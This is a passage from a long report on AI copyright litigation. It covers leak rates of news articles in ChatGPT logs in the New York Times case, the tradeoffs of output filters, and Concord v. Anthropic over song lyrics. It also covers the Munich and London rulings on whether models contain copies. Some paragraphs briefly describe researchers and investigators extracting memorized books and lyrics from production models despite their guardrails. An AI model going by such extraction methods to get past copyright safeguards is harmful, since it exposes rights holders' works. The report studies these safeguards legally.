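Researchers designed most of the tests described so far to make copying likely, so the results don't show how often it happens to somebody asking for a recipe or a news summary. The best evidence comes from a lawsuit in which experts for The New York Times, other publishers and OpenAI have searched millions of real ChatGPT conversations for copied articles. All of them found very few.

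### The lawsuit so far

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Its complaint included examples of ChatGPT reproducing chunks of articles almost word for word. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI called this a "rare bug" and said the newspaper might have "intentionally manipulated prompts" and picked its examples from many attempts. OpenAI has kept to that position, and its web page *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes the prompting behind the examples as "not how people use ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still asking the court in March 2026 to make the publishers hand over those prompts.

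A group of daily newspapers, the technology publisher Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept are now plaintiffs alongside the Times. On 4 September 2026, the publishers, OpenAI and Microsoft each asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. OpenAI argues that training on news articles is fair use. The publishers argue that neither training on articles nor copying them through web search is fair use (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026).

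The publishers have not yet asked for a ruling on what OpenAI's models output. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that they are holding those claims back until the court decides whether to penalize OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. In early November, the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment decision, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

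### What the experts counted

In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). OpenAI's expert searched them for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim copies. OpenAI reported this count in September 2026 and repeated it in a filing on 23 October, which PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarizes.

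The table also gives the rates from the publishers' experts, as OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports them. The last two rows come from a parallel lawsuit by novelists and other authors, in which OpenAI (2026) filed a separate brief.

| Whose expert or side | Type of work | Copies per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Articles | 1.2 |
| The Times and the daily newspapers | Articles | 1.1 |
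| Ziff Davis | Articles | 0.2 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | Articles | 0.08 |
| The Intercept | Articles | 0.02 |
| OpenAI | Books | 0.7 |
| The authors | Books | 0.3 |

These rates don't all come from the same sample. At The Intercept's rate, 20 million conversations would contain less than half a copy, so its expert must have searched a larger collection. The publishers' experts presumably looked for their own clients' articles, which would explain why the smaller publishers have lower rates. None of the rates exceeds about one conversation in 800,000.

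The definition of a copy matters more than these differences. In its brief, OpenAI counts "verbatim" copies of articles and "verbatim or near-verbatim" copies of books, but gives no minimum length for either. The longest article matches were 29 and 43 words. Twelve of the 14 book matches had 32 words or fewer, below Cooper's minimum of roughly 37 words for a research claim, and the other two had 67 and 122.

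A verbatim count also leaves out near-verbatim copies. Google reported about 24 approximate copies for each exact one in Gemma 3's output. Nobody knows whether that ratio holds for ChatGPT, but if it did, the 20 million conversations would contain several hundred copied passages.

To decide whether an article is in the defendants' collections, the Times and the daily newspapers count a match if at least 80% of the article's three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. This test would work poorly for a chatbot's answers, because an answer that repeated two paragraphs of a long article would not count as a match.

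The plaintiffs have also used a much broader measure, which counts any conversation with relevant output. In July 2025, their expert estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations would qualify, or 10 to 60 per million. OpenAI (2025) treated this as a concession that nearly all the conversations were irrelevant. The estimated rate is still 8 to 50 times the rate of verbatim copies.

### From 24 copies to a rate

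Twenty-four copies in 20 million conversations is a rate of 1.2 per million. With a count this small, chance could have changed the result noticeably. If leaks are rare and independent of one another, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the 95% interval is about 0.8 to 1.8 per million. Those limits correspond to true averages of 15.4 and 35.7 copies per 20 million conversations. The lower average would produce 24 or more copies only 2.5% of the time, and the higher would produce 24 or fewer equally often. The uncertainty is larger if a few users each caused several of the copies.

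That interval accounts only for sampling error, not for leaks of anyone else's work. The expert searched only for articles these publishers say they own. They claim more than 10.8 million, but ChatGPT's training data also included text from countless other websites. Adding the 14 book matches raises the rate to 1.9 per million, assuming the two counts don't overlap. The rate for all copyrighted text must be higher still, but nobody has measured it.

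The count also comes from a system that already had guardrails. OpenAI says it removes repeated text before training, including near-copies and, for later models, passages that book reviews often quote. That could remove the repeated quotations from many of the forty reviews of the ferry novel. OpenAI also adjusts training to discourage memorization and trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. As a final safeguard, it checks output with a Bloom filter. Checking against the full training data would be infeasible, so the filter holds only sequences that OpenAI's tests found more likely to leak.

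The 24 copies therefore got past all of this. They suggest that the guardrails work fairly well, that ordinary users rarely prompt the model in ways that lead to copying, or both. Separating these explanations would require a comparison group of conversations without guardrails.

The results may also be out of date. The authors' lawsuit covers models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, which are several generations old.

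### The fight over the sample

In July 2026 the publishers, filing as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations during the lawsuit, including some the court had told it to keep. They also say OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the conversations chosen for the sample, leaving too few that used web search. OpenAI's first version of the sample had 19 billion redactions, and the magistrate judge called it "unusable". According to the publishers, a later version still hides some of their names and web addresses, which makes it harder to search.

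Replacing a tenth of the sample means that 2 million of the original conversations are missing. If these contained copies at ten times the measured rate, there would be 24 among them, and the total would nearly double. To bring the overall rate up to one in 10,000, the missing conversations would need about 2,000 copies, or one in a thousand. That seems unlikely, unless people tend to delete the conversations in which they copied an article. Some may do so, for instance if they were trying to get round a paywall.

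So the publishers have good reasons to doubt the exact figure, but verbatim leaks would be common only if their allegations were true to a rather extreme degree.

### Memorized articles and fetched articles

ChatGPT can also repeat an article it has just looked up. When it searches the web, it turns the user's question into a search query, receives links and short snippets from Microsoft's Bing, and picks pages to open. It then uses excerpts from those pages to write an answer. The model can therefore copy a paragraph from an excerpt without having memorized it.

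Some guardrails against leaking training data don't work for articles the software fetches from the web. Removing duplicates from the training data does nothing about an article published this morning, and a filter built from old training data won't recognize it. But the software already has the page it fetched, so it can compare the answer with the source directly, without a huge index of news articles. OpenAI says its model limits how many words from any one source can appear in an answer. Publishers can also tell OpenAI's web crawler not to visit their sites, but they can't remove an article from a model that has already trained on it.

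A text match alone can't show whether ChatGPT memorized an article in training or fetched it from the web, and the sample contains both kinds of conversation. The publishers' complaint that the sample has too few searches therefore matters most for fetched text. The law may also treat memorized and fetched text differently. According to Rijo, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argues in a brief supporting neither side that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't.

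### How many harmless conversations a filter would stop

Suppose OpenAI added another filter that caught every remaining copy of the publishers' articles and wrongly stopped 0.1% of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it would stop 1.2 with a leak and about 1,000 without one, or roughly 830 harmless conversations for each leak (95% interval: about 560 to 1,300).

The result is worse if the filter checks each answer separately. The 20 million conversations contain 95 million answers, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% per answer would block 95,000 harmless answers to catch 24 copies, or about 4,000 for each copy.

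For half of the stopped conversations to contain a real leak, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.00012%. Anthropic's latest classifier, which screens for dangerous requests rather than leaks, refuses 0.05% of real traffic. A leak filter that stopped harmless conversations at that rate would still stop about 400 of them per leak.

A second, slower check could reduce false alarms by comparing each flagged answer with the original article. If it cleared 99% of the harmless flagged answers, only about eight false alarms would remain for each leak. A false alarm also inconveniences the user less if the system rewrites the flagged sentence, as BloomScrub does, instead of refusing to answer.

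The filter could also run only where leaks are likely. Suppose one conversation in a thousand asks about a particular article, and all the leaks happen in those conversations. In a million conversations, the filter would then check 1,000, catch the same 1.2 leaks and stop about one harmless conversation. This could work well for a news assistant, but it would miss leaks where the model recites an article without being asked about one.

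The calculation also depends on what leaks. Interrupting hundreds of people to stop a 29-word quotation from an old news story seems unjustified, but it might be justified if the filter stopped someone's medical records or home address from getting out. The figures also assume that the filter is added to OpenAI's existing guardrails. If it replaced them, it would probably have more leaks to catch for the same number of mistakes.

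### What ordinary prompts bring out

Academic studies of ordinary prompts give much higher figures, mostly because they count something else. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave popular chatbots everyday tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial, and looked for runs of at least 50 characters that also appear on the internet. For some kinds of task, these runs made up as much as 15% of the chatbots' text, and in the worst cases they made up a whole answer. People given the same tasks produced far less matching text.

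Fifty characters is only eight or nine words, and much of what matches at that length is stock phrasing. The human comparison shows that chatbots repeat existing text more than people do, but not every match is a leak. The court experts were looking for particular articles by particular publishers, so it can be true both that chatbots often reuse short runs of words from the internet and that they very rarely recite a news story.

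Barmina and colleagues' newer results with everyday sentences are consistent with this. So is another experiment by OpenAI's expert, who questioned OpenAI's models on 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 answers. That result doesn't rule out rare copying, because a model that copied an article in 44 of every million answers would still have about a 5% chance of copying none in 68,000 answers.

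### What the models hold

A model may have memorized a lot even if it rarely leaks. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tested whether open-weight models had memorized whole books. Even the largest models had memorized little of most books tested. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of a few, including the first *Harry Potter* novel and *1984*, which an average over many books would hide.

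A determined user can still extract training data despite commercial guardrails. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered long passages of books from production models that had safeguards in place.

The publishers' experts also tried to extract articles from OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI, they obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works they targeted, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those. In the authors' case, the longest continuous passage anyone extracted was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62% of the book. These shares are small, as OpenAI presents them, but even 2% of 10.8 million articles would be more than 200,000.

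### Sag's case for judging realistic use

Fair use depends partly on whether a use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026), a law professor at Emory University, argues that courts should judge this by a model's output under realistic conditions. On this view, copying inside a machine is fair if it doesn't deliver the author's expression to a new audience and doesn't cause significant harm to the market for the work. The brief supports neither side, though OpenAI has quoted it among the briefs that favour its position.

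The Google Books case is a precedent for tolerating some leakage. A US appeals court allowed Google to scan whole books and show short snippets in search results, even though the authors' experts had pieced together 16% of a book from them. By that standard, 24 short copies in 20 million conversations is very little. People don't cancel a newspaper subscription because a chatbot might give them 29 words of an article once in a million conversations.

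The reply is that even a rare leak can show that the model stores a copy, if the leaked text is long and didn't come from a web search. A low leak rate shows only that the model rarely outputs that copy. Whether stored text legally counts as a copy is a separate question, but if it does, the publishers can object to the copy itself, however rarely anyone sees it.

Sag's test is better for estimating lost readers and subscriptions, and it gives developers a reason to maintain their guardrails. But it is a poor way to predict what would happen without them. Realistic use of an open-weight model includes running it with no filter, so its developer can't rely on ChatGPT's leak rate.

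OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models every week. If each had just one conversation a week, and the measured rate still applied, ChatGPT would produce about 1,200 copies of these publishers' articles every week, or about 62,000 a year. That is a lot of copies for the publishers, even though hardly any users would ever see one.

The travel company can't rely on ChatGPT's rate either. All 20 million conversations come from the consumer version of ChatGPT, and a business that builds its own assistant on OpenAI's models has different prompts, settings and users. Records of how such businesses use the models might have shown the rate for their assistants, but the News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI destroyed nearly all of those records.

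## Music publishers v. Anthropic: is the user or the developer responsible for leaked lyrics?

In October 2023, eight music publishers, including Concord, ABKCO and several Universal companies, sued Anthropic over song lyrics. They say Anthropic infringed their copyrights by training Claude on the lyrics and by giving the lyrics to users. Anthropic says that when Claude outputs lyrics, the person who typed the prompt made the copy.

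The case began in Tennessee with 500 songs and now covers 499. It has been before Judge Eumi Lee in California since 2024. The publishers' main claim is direct infringement, that Anthropic itself copied the lyrics. They also brought secondary claims, which would make Anthropic liable for copying by Claude's users.

### The guardrail agreement

A month after suing, the publishers asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. They wanted Anthropic to stop training on their lyrics and to keep its existing guardrails. According to *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a client note by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Anthropic had told the court that the guardrails made it "unlikely" that any user could get a material portion of the songs, while the publishers thought they looked "far from perfect". Neither side wanted the guardrails removed,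 so they settled that part of the request, and Lee approved their agreement on 2 January 2025.

Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) requires Anthropic to maintain its guardrails on existing models and products. On new ones, Anthropic must apply guardrails to prompts and answers "in a manner consistent with" those it already has. It may change how the guardrails work if the changes don't make them materially less effective. A future Claude could therefore have an entirely different filter if it blocked lyrics about as well.

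The agreement also gives the publishers a way to complain. Suppose a publisher finds that a new Claude model will recite a verse of one of its songs. The publisher can notify Anthropic in writing that its guardrails aren't working. Anthropic must respond quickly and investigate, with the publisher's cooperation. It must then explain in writing when and how it will fix the problem, or state clearly that it won't. The publisher can still ask the court to step in, and the court can enforce the agreement.

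The agreement gives the publishers more than rightsholders get from the contracts between developers and their business customers, but its promise about guardrails would be hard to enforce. It doesn't describe the guardrails, set an acceptable leak rate or give a deadline in days. To show that a change had made the guardrails worse, the publishers would need to know how well they worked before. A fixed test, such as asking each new model for the lyrics to all 500 songs and counting how many it reproduced, would have helped.

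The agreement is not an admission of fault, and only these publishers can use it. If Claude recited the ferry novel, the novelist could write to Anthropic, but the agreement wouldn't entitle her to a reply.

### The March 2025 rulings

On 25 March 2025, Lee refused to stop Anthropic from training on the lyrics. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Beats Publishers' Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit* (2025) reports that she called the request "elusive and poorly defined" because the publishers couldn't say how many songs it would cover. Sookman (2025), in *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments*, adds that the request might have included songs the publishers hadn't shown they owned or controlled.

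The publishers also had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money couldn't later repair. They argued that training on their lyrics damaged their reputation and the market for licences. Brittain (2025), reporting for Reuters, quotes Lee's objection that the publishers wanted her to define a market for AI training licences before it was settled whether training was fair use. If training is fair use, Anthropic doesn't need a licence. Lee also found that damages could compensate for any harm, according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*.

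This ruling contains little about leaks. Sookman notes that the publishers didn't pursue the argument that Claude's output caused irreparable harm, presumably because the guardrail agreement had dealt with that harm for the time being.

The next day, Lee dismissed both secondary claims. A company commits contributory infringement if it knows about somebody else's infringement and materially contributes to it or induces it. It commits vicarious infringement if it could supervise the infringing conduct and has a direct financial interest in it. Both claims therefore require that somebody else infringed. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability, DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (2025), the publishers hadn't specifically alleged infringement by any third party, or that Anthropic knew of any such infringement. Lee allowed them to try again.

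### How guardrails became evidence

The publishers filed a new complaint in April 2025, and this time the claims survived a motion to dismiss. They gave five reasons to think Anthropic knew what users were doing, and Lee found one of them, the guardrails, sufficient. She explained her reasoning in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (6 October 2025).

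The publishers alleged that Anthropic had adopted "limited guardrails" before the lawsuit because it had detected Claude producing their lyrics. They also alleged that Anthropic had collected prompts and answers containing those lyrics to improve the guardrails, learned of the specific prompt each time someone set off a guardrail, and studied cases where the guardrails had failed. Lee concluded that if all this was true, Anthropic had actual knowledge of specific infringements.

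Anthropic said it was "not true". At that stage, however, a judge must accept a plaintiff's factual allegations, and Lee noted that Anthropic could dispute them later. She therefore decided only that the publishers had a plausible claim.

The vicarious liability claim survived because the publishers alleged that Anthropic earns money when a user requests lyrics and again when its paid API, which businesses use to access Claude, supplies them.

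Lee also revived a claim about missing copyright notices. This one is partly about training data, unlike the claim that failed in the Copilot case. The publishers say Anthropic chose a tool called Newspaper for extracting text from web pages because it removed copyright notices more thoroughly than an alternative called jusText. Anthropic says the publishers haven't shown that it removed any notices.

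### Volitional conduct: who makes the copy?

Under American law, a company is directly liable for a copy only if the company's "volitional conduct" caused the copy to be made. The term mainly refers to causation, not intention. A shop with a self-service photocopier doesn't infringe each time a customer copies a book, because the customer brings the book and presses the button. The customer, however, can infringe even if she believes that copying the book is allowed.

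Early in the case, Anthropic (2024) argued that the publishers themselves had engaged in the volitional conduct by prompting Claude for their own lyrics. In its April 2026 request for summary judgment, Anthropic again argues that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026).

The publishers had asked for a ruling in their favour a month earlier. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), they rely on cases in which courts held that a company acts volitionally if it controls the copying or selects the material to be copied, stored or transmitted. They say Anthropic chose the training data, put it on its servers and built the system that sends lyrics to users. They also cite a ruling about Redbubble, an online marketplace, in which automated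 steps still counted as volitional because the company had designed its software to carry them out for its own profit.

This dispute became more important on 20 April 2026, when the publishers gave notice that they were permanently dropping both secondary claims. Anthropic had declined to agree to the dismissal, according to Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III With Prejudice* (2026), and instead asked the court for judgment on those claims. The notice gives no reason for dropping them.

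Those claims were the publishers' fallback in case Lee decided that users make the copies. Without them, such a ruling would probably leave the publishers with no infringement claim against Anthropic for Claude's output, although they could still sue over training. But the publishers no longer have to argue both that Anthropic makes the copies and that its users do.

### If the user asks for the lyrics

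Suppose a user asks Claude for the lyrics to "The Six O'Clock Boat" and gets the whole song. Anthropic's argument is strongest in this kind of case, because the user named the song and wanted a copy.

The comparison with a photocopier doesn't quite work, because the user supplied only a song title and the lyrics came from Claude. The exchange is more like a customer asking a shop assistant for a particular book and the assistant fetching and copying it, in which case most people would say the shop made the copy.

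Anthropic says it never picked out these songs. In its reply brief, summarized in PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026), it says that lyrics are a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of words it collected and that it didn't specifically look for them. Downloading most of the public web involves little selection of any particular song.

The publishers have some evidence of a more deliberate choice. According to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion* (2026), they point to a dataset Anthropic published for fine-tuning models, which they say contains requests for lyrics to songs in the lawsuit. Anthropic's human reviewers allegedly chose answers with accurate lyrics over inaccurate ones. The reviewers may have been rewarding accuracy, but training a model on those choices would still teach it to recite lyrics.

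Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has also declared that the company has "no interest" in these publishers' works specifically and that similar works are interchangeable for training. PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) reports that the publishers argue this undermines Anthropic's fair use defence. Kaplan's declaration also weakens the case for blaming the user, because if Anthropic didn't need these lyrics, it could have tried to leave them out of the training data, which no user can do.

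So a direct request for lyrics could go either way. The user chose the song, but Anthropic supplied the words.

### If the user asks for an original song

Another user asks Claude for an original song about missing a ferry, and Claude reproduces the chorus of "The Six O'Clock Boat". The user has never heard that song and posts the result online as her own.

According to Music Business Worldwide, the publishers say Anthropic's own records show Claude reproducing lyrics in response to requests for translations, chords, homework help and new songs. They claim that in many cases the users hadn't asked for the lyrics.

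On Anthropic's view, the woman who asked for an original song would be the direct infringer and could owe damages for a copy she tried to avoid. Concord Music Group and the other publishers object that this would punish users for infringements they "never requested and could not control".

The publishers have much the better argument here. Anthropic could say that it didn't want the copy either and cite its guardrails as evidence, but volitional conduct is about what caused the copy. Training on the song, rather than the user's request for a ferry song, explains why Claude produced this chorus.

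A court could also decide that neither the user nor Anthropic acted volitionally, since the user didn't ask for the song and Claude generated it automatically. The songwriter would then have nobody to sue for direct infringement, at least until someone posted the song. Secondary liability wouldn't help, because it requires a direct infringer.

Not every song Claude writes raises the same problem:

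| The user asks for | Claude writes | Who most plausibly made an infringing copy? |
|---|---|---|
| The lyrics to a named song | Those lyrics | The user or Anthropic |
| An original song | The lyrics to an existing song | Anthropic |
| An original song | A mixture of lines from several songs | Anthropic, if the mixture infringes |
| An original song | New lyrics in a familiar style | Probably nobody |

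The publishers also object to the last kind because they say it competes with human songwriters. That argument concerns whether training is fair use, and a filter for copied lyrics wouldn't address it.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a deployer is involved. If the ferry song came from the travel company's writing assistant, which ran on Claude, the company would have built the product without choosing the training data or the song, so it looks less like the copier than Anthropic does. But if the company put the song in an advertisement, it would be making and distributing its own copies.

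### Copies made by the publishers' investigators

The publishers say that when their investigators asked directly, Claude gave exact or nearly exact lyrics to all 499 songs. Robert Leonard, a linguistics expert they hired, compared the answers with the originals and found that they matched largely word for word.

Anthropic objects that the publishers' own agents prompted many of these outputs. Together with its argument about volitional conduct, this would be a strong defence. If the person who writes the prompt makes the copy, and that person works for the copyright owner, the owner has copied its own song, which isn't infringement.

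If Anthropic makes the copy, though, it hardly matters who asked for it. Concord Music Group and the other publishers cite cases in which investigators' evidence was enough. In one, the copyright owners' investigator repeatedly accessed films and shows through TickBox TV, a streaming device, which was evidence that ordinary users could get them too.

Test requests are good evidence of what Claude would output, but the 499 successful ones can't be compared with the leak rates in the Times case, which came from real conversations.

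How often Claude reproduced the lyrics may matter less in this case, because American law lets copyright owners claim a fixed range of damages for each work, regardless of the number of copies. The limit is $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful, or just under $75 million for 499 songs. A court could award much less, and might well do so if few users had seen the lyrics.

### When the guardrails began and how well they work

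The two sides disagree about when Anthropic introduced its guardrails, and the publishers' emphasis has changed. In their 2025 complaint, they said Anthropic had guardrails before the lawsuit, which helped them show that Anthropic knew about the lyrics. In 2026, they say Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after they sued, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). That helps them argue that Anthropic originally wanted Claude to recite lyrics.

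These accounts may be consistent. The earlier guardrails may have been weak, or not mainly about copyright. Anthropic may also be right that it has long used guardrails against reproducing lyrics and later strengthened them.

Anthropic's expert calls the current guardrails "extremely effective". The publishers reply that Claude kept reproducing lyrics after they sued, including those to "American Girl", "Dog Days Are Over" and "White Christmas". A few failures don't disprove the expert's claim, since even a very good filter will miss something. A leak rate from real conversations would be more informative than the expert's description or the publishers' examples.

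Anthropic also uses its guardrails to defend the training. It argues that it can't have trained Claude in order to reproduce lyrics if it stops Claude from doing so. This is persuasive only if the guardrails existed, or were at least planned, when Anthropic trained the models. Better guardrails now would reduce future leaks, but they wouldn't show what Anthropic intended in 2023.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the case a little harder to defend when he testified that models shouldn't output copyrighted content because "it's against the law to do so". The publishers quote this as an admission that leaked lyrics aren't fair use. But Amodei isn't a lawyer, and his remark doesn't settle whether Anthropic or the user breaks the law.

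### The October 2026 hearings

Lee heard the two requests for summary judgment on 21 October 2026. The publishers' lawyer, Matt Oppenheim, said that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics in six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). These were requests for new lyrics, so the figure doesn't measure how often Claude leaked existing ones. Lee asked how Claude's songwriting supported the claim that demand for the publishers' songs was under threat. Anthropic's lawyer, Sonal Mehta, said the publishers hadn't identified any specific harm to the market.

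Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that Lee also suggested "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use and asked how to "slice and dice" the case. At another hearing on 30 October, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Her frustration is understandable, because a recited song, a mash-up and a new song may each need a different answer.

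She doesn't appear to have ruled on the summary judgment requests since then.

### The related lawsuits

In October 2025, the publishers tried to add a claim that Anthropic had pirated works using BitTorrent, a file-sharing tool. Lee refused to allow it because they hadn't investigated it diligently enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Dodges Music Publishers' Piracy Claim in AI Suit* (2025). In January 2026 they filed a second lawsuit, which accuses Anthropic of infringing sheet music and songbooks. It covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion.

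Anthropic asked the court to dismiss part of that lawsuit. Much of its request was about Claude's output, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit*, and Amodei asked the court to remove him from the direct infringement claim. On 4 November 2026, a judge dismissed claims against both Anthropic and Amodei but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

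BMG, another music company, filed its own lawsuit over lyrics in March 2026. A Munich court has already ruled on German lyrics in OpenAI's models.

### Does this discourage companies from building guardrails?

The October 2025 ruling seems to create a bad incentive, because a company without guardrails would have fewer records for a plaintiff to find. Anthropic built a system to stop leaks, and the publishers used it to show that Anthropic knew about them. Complete Music Update's *Anthropic's own guardrails revive full copyright lawsuit from litigious music publishers* makes much the same point in its headline.

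American evidence law addresses a similar problem with accidents. If a shop mends a broken step after a customer falls, the customer generally can't use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent, partly because allowing this would discourage repairs. But the rule covers only measures taken after the harm, so it might not help a company that had guardrails from the start.

The incentive is weaker than it looks, though. Lee relied less on the existence of guardrails than on what Anthropic allegedly learned from operating them. Contributory infringement also requires more than knowledge. Under the test Lee quoted for online services, a company is liable if it knows about specific infringing material, could take "simple measures" to prevent further damage, and continues to provide access anyway. Anthropic would be in a better position if it learned that Claude was reciting "The Six O'Clock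 Boat" and promptly blocked the lyrics than if it learned this from a letter and did nothing.

Avoiding knowledge doesn't offer much protection either. Courts can treat wilful blindness (deliberately not confirming what you strongly suspect) as knowledge. Direct infringement doesn't require knowledge, so a company with no guardrails would still be exposed to the main claim in this case, probably more so. Guardrails can also help a defendant, as Anthropic's fair use argument shows.

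The greater danger is that companies keep the filter but stop studying its failures. A filter can block a song without recording who asked for it or what Claude wrote. That would help protect users' privacy and leave less evidence for a lawsuit, but it would also make it harder for the company to learn which songs the filter was missing. A court could reduce this problem by giving a company credit for investigating leaks and fixing them within a reasonable time. The procedure in the guardrail agreement would be a decent model, especially with a deadline added.

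Lee probably won't decide in this case whether the guardrails gave Anthropic the knowledge the publishers alleged, because the publishers have abandoned the claim that depended on it. Publishers could still use the same argument against deployers. If the travel company launched its assistant even though the test report it keeps for Microsoft showed the assistant reciting "The Six O'Clock Boat", the song's publisher would have useful evidence. The company would be harder to blame if the report also showed that it had blocked the song before launch.

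## Rulings in Munich, London and Delhi on whether a model contains copies

The music publishers and Anthropic disagree about who makes the copy when Claude answers a prompt. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London gave different answers to a separate question, whether a model already contains a copy before anyone prompts it. A case in Delhi raised related issues in 2026.

Whether the model itself counts as a copy determines how much infringement an output filter can prevent. Suppose a developer's filter blocks every passage of the ferry novel. The filter has prevented the infringement if only outputs count, but if the model itself counts as a copy, the filter leaves that copy in place.

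*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* explains that, under American law, a copy inside a model would infringe even if no user ever saw it, unless the developer had a defence such as fair use. Anyone who copied the model would also be copying the novel. The table shows the consequences if no defence applies, excluding any claim about training.

| Situation | If the model counts as a copy | If only outputs count |
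|---|---|---|
| The developer's filter blocks the whole novel | The developer infringes | Nobody infringes |
| The filter misses a long passage | The model and the output both infringe | Only the output infringes |
| The travel company rents the model | The company holds no copy of the novel | The company holds no copy of the novel |
| The travel company downloads an open-weight model | The company infringes by downloading it | Downloading the model is lawful |

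A court could also order a company to destroy an infringing model, which The New York Times has requested in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

### Munich: nine songs in GPT-4

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics to nine well-known German songs. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the songs include "Atemlos", "Männer" and "Über den Wolken", and the case concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GEMA argued that the models had memorized the lyrics and that ChatGPT repeated large parts of them word for word in response to simple queries.

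The Munich Regional Court ruled mostly in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court found reproduction both in the model and in the answers users received. The court was convinced that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models, according to *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The simple prompts support this finding, since they did not supply the lyrics and the words must have come from somewhere else.

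OpenAI could not shift responsibility for the outputs to its users. According to the summary of the reasoning in Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, OpenAI operated the models, had trained them on lyrics selected as training data, and was responsible for their architecture and for the memorization. The prompts were simple, so the models largely determined what the answers contained.

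This is close to the music publishers' argument against Anthropic, but the Munich court applied it even where users had asked for the lyrics. The reasoning would be weaker if a user had worked hard to extract a song or had supplied much of the text. The ruling also doesn't settle who is responsible when the developer and the deployer are different companies, because OpenAI was both. If the travel company's assistant recited "Atemlos", most of the court's reasons would support holding the developer responsible, although the travel company would be operating the service.

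Mistakes in the lyrics didn't help OpenAI's copyright defense, because the original elements were still recognizable. So a filter like MemFree, which lets near-verbatim copies through, probably wouldn't have helped either. But the court rejected a separate claim that ChatGPT had violated songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

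GEMA won an injunction, damages and a right to information. Hogan Lovells reports that OpenAI must stop reproducing the lyrics and stop storing them on any infrastructure in Germany. Read literally, the storage ban means that even a perfect output filter wouldn't be enough for a model running in a German data centre. OpenAI would have to remove the lyrics from the model or run it somewhere else.

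The Munich ruling is not final, as Hogan Lovells lists OpenAI's appeal to the Higher Regional Court in Munich as pending. The lower court saw no need to ask the European Court of Justice for guidance, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025).

### London: a model that stored no photographs

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, which licenses photographs, originally made claims about both training and outputs, but abandoned them after accepting that there was no evidence of training in the UK, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains. The judge, Joanna Smith, later recorded in the court's order that she hadn't ruled on those claims, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement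 findings*.

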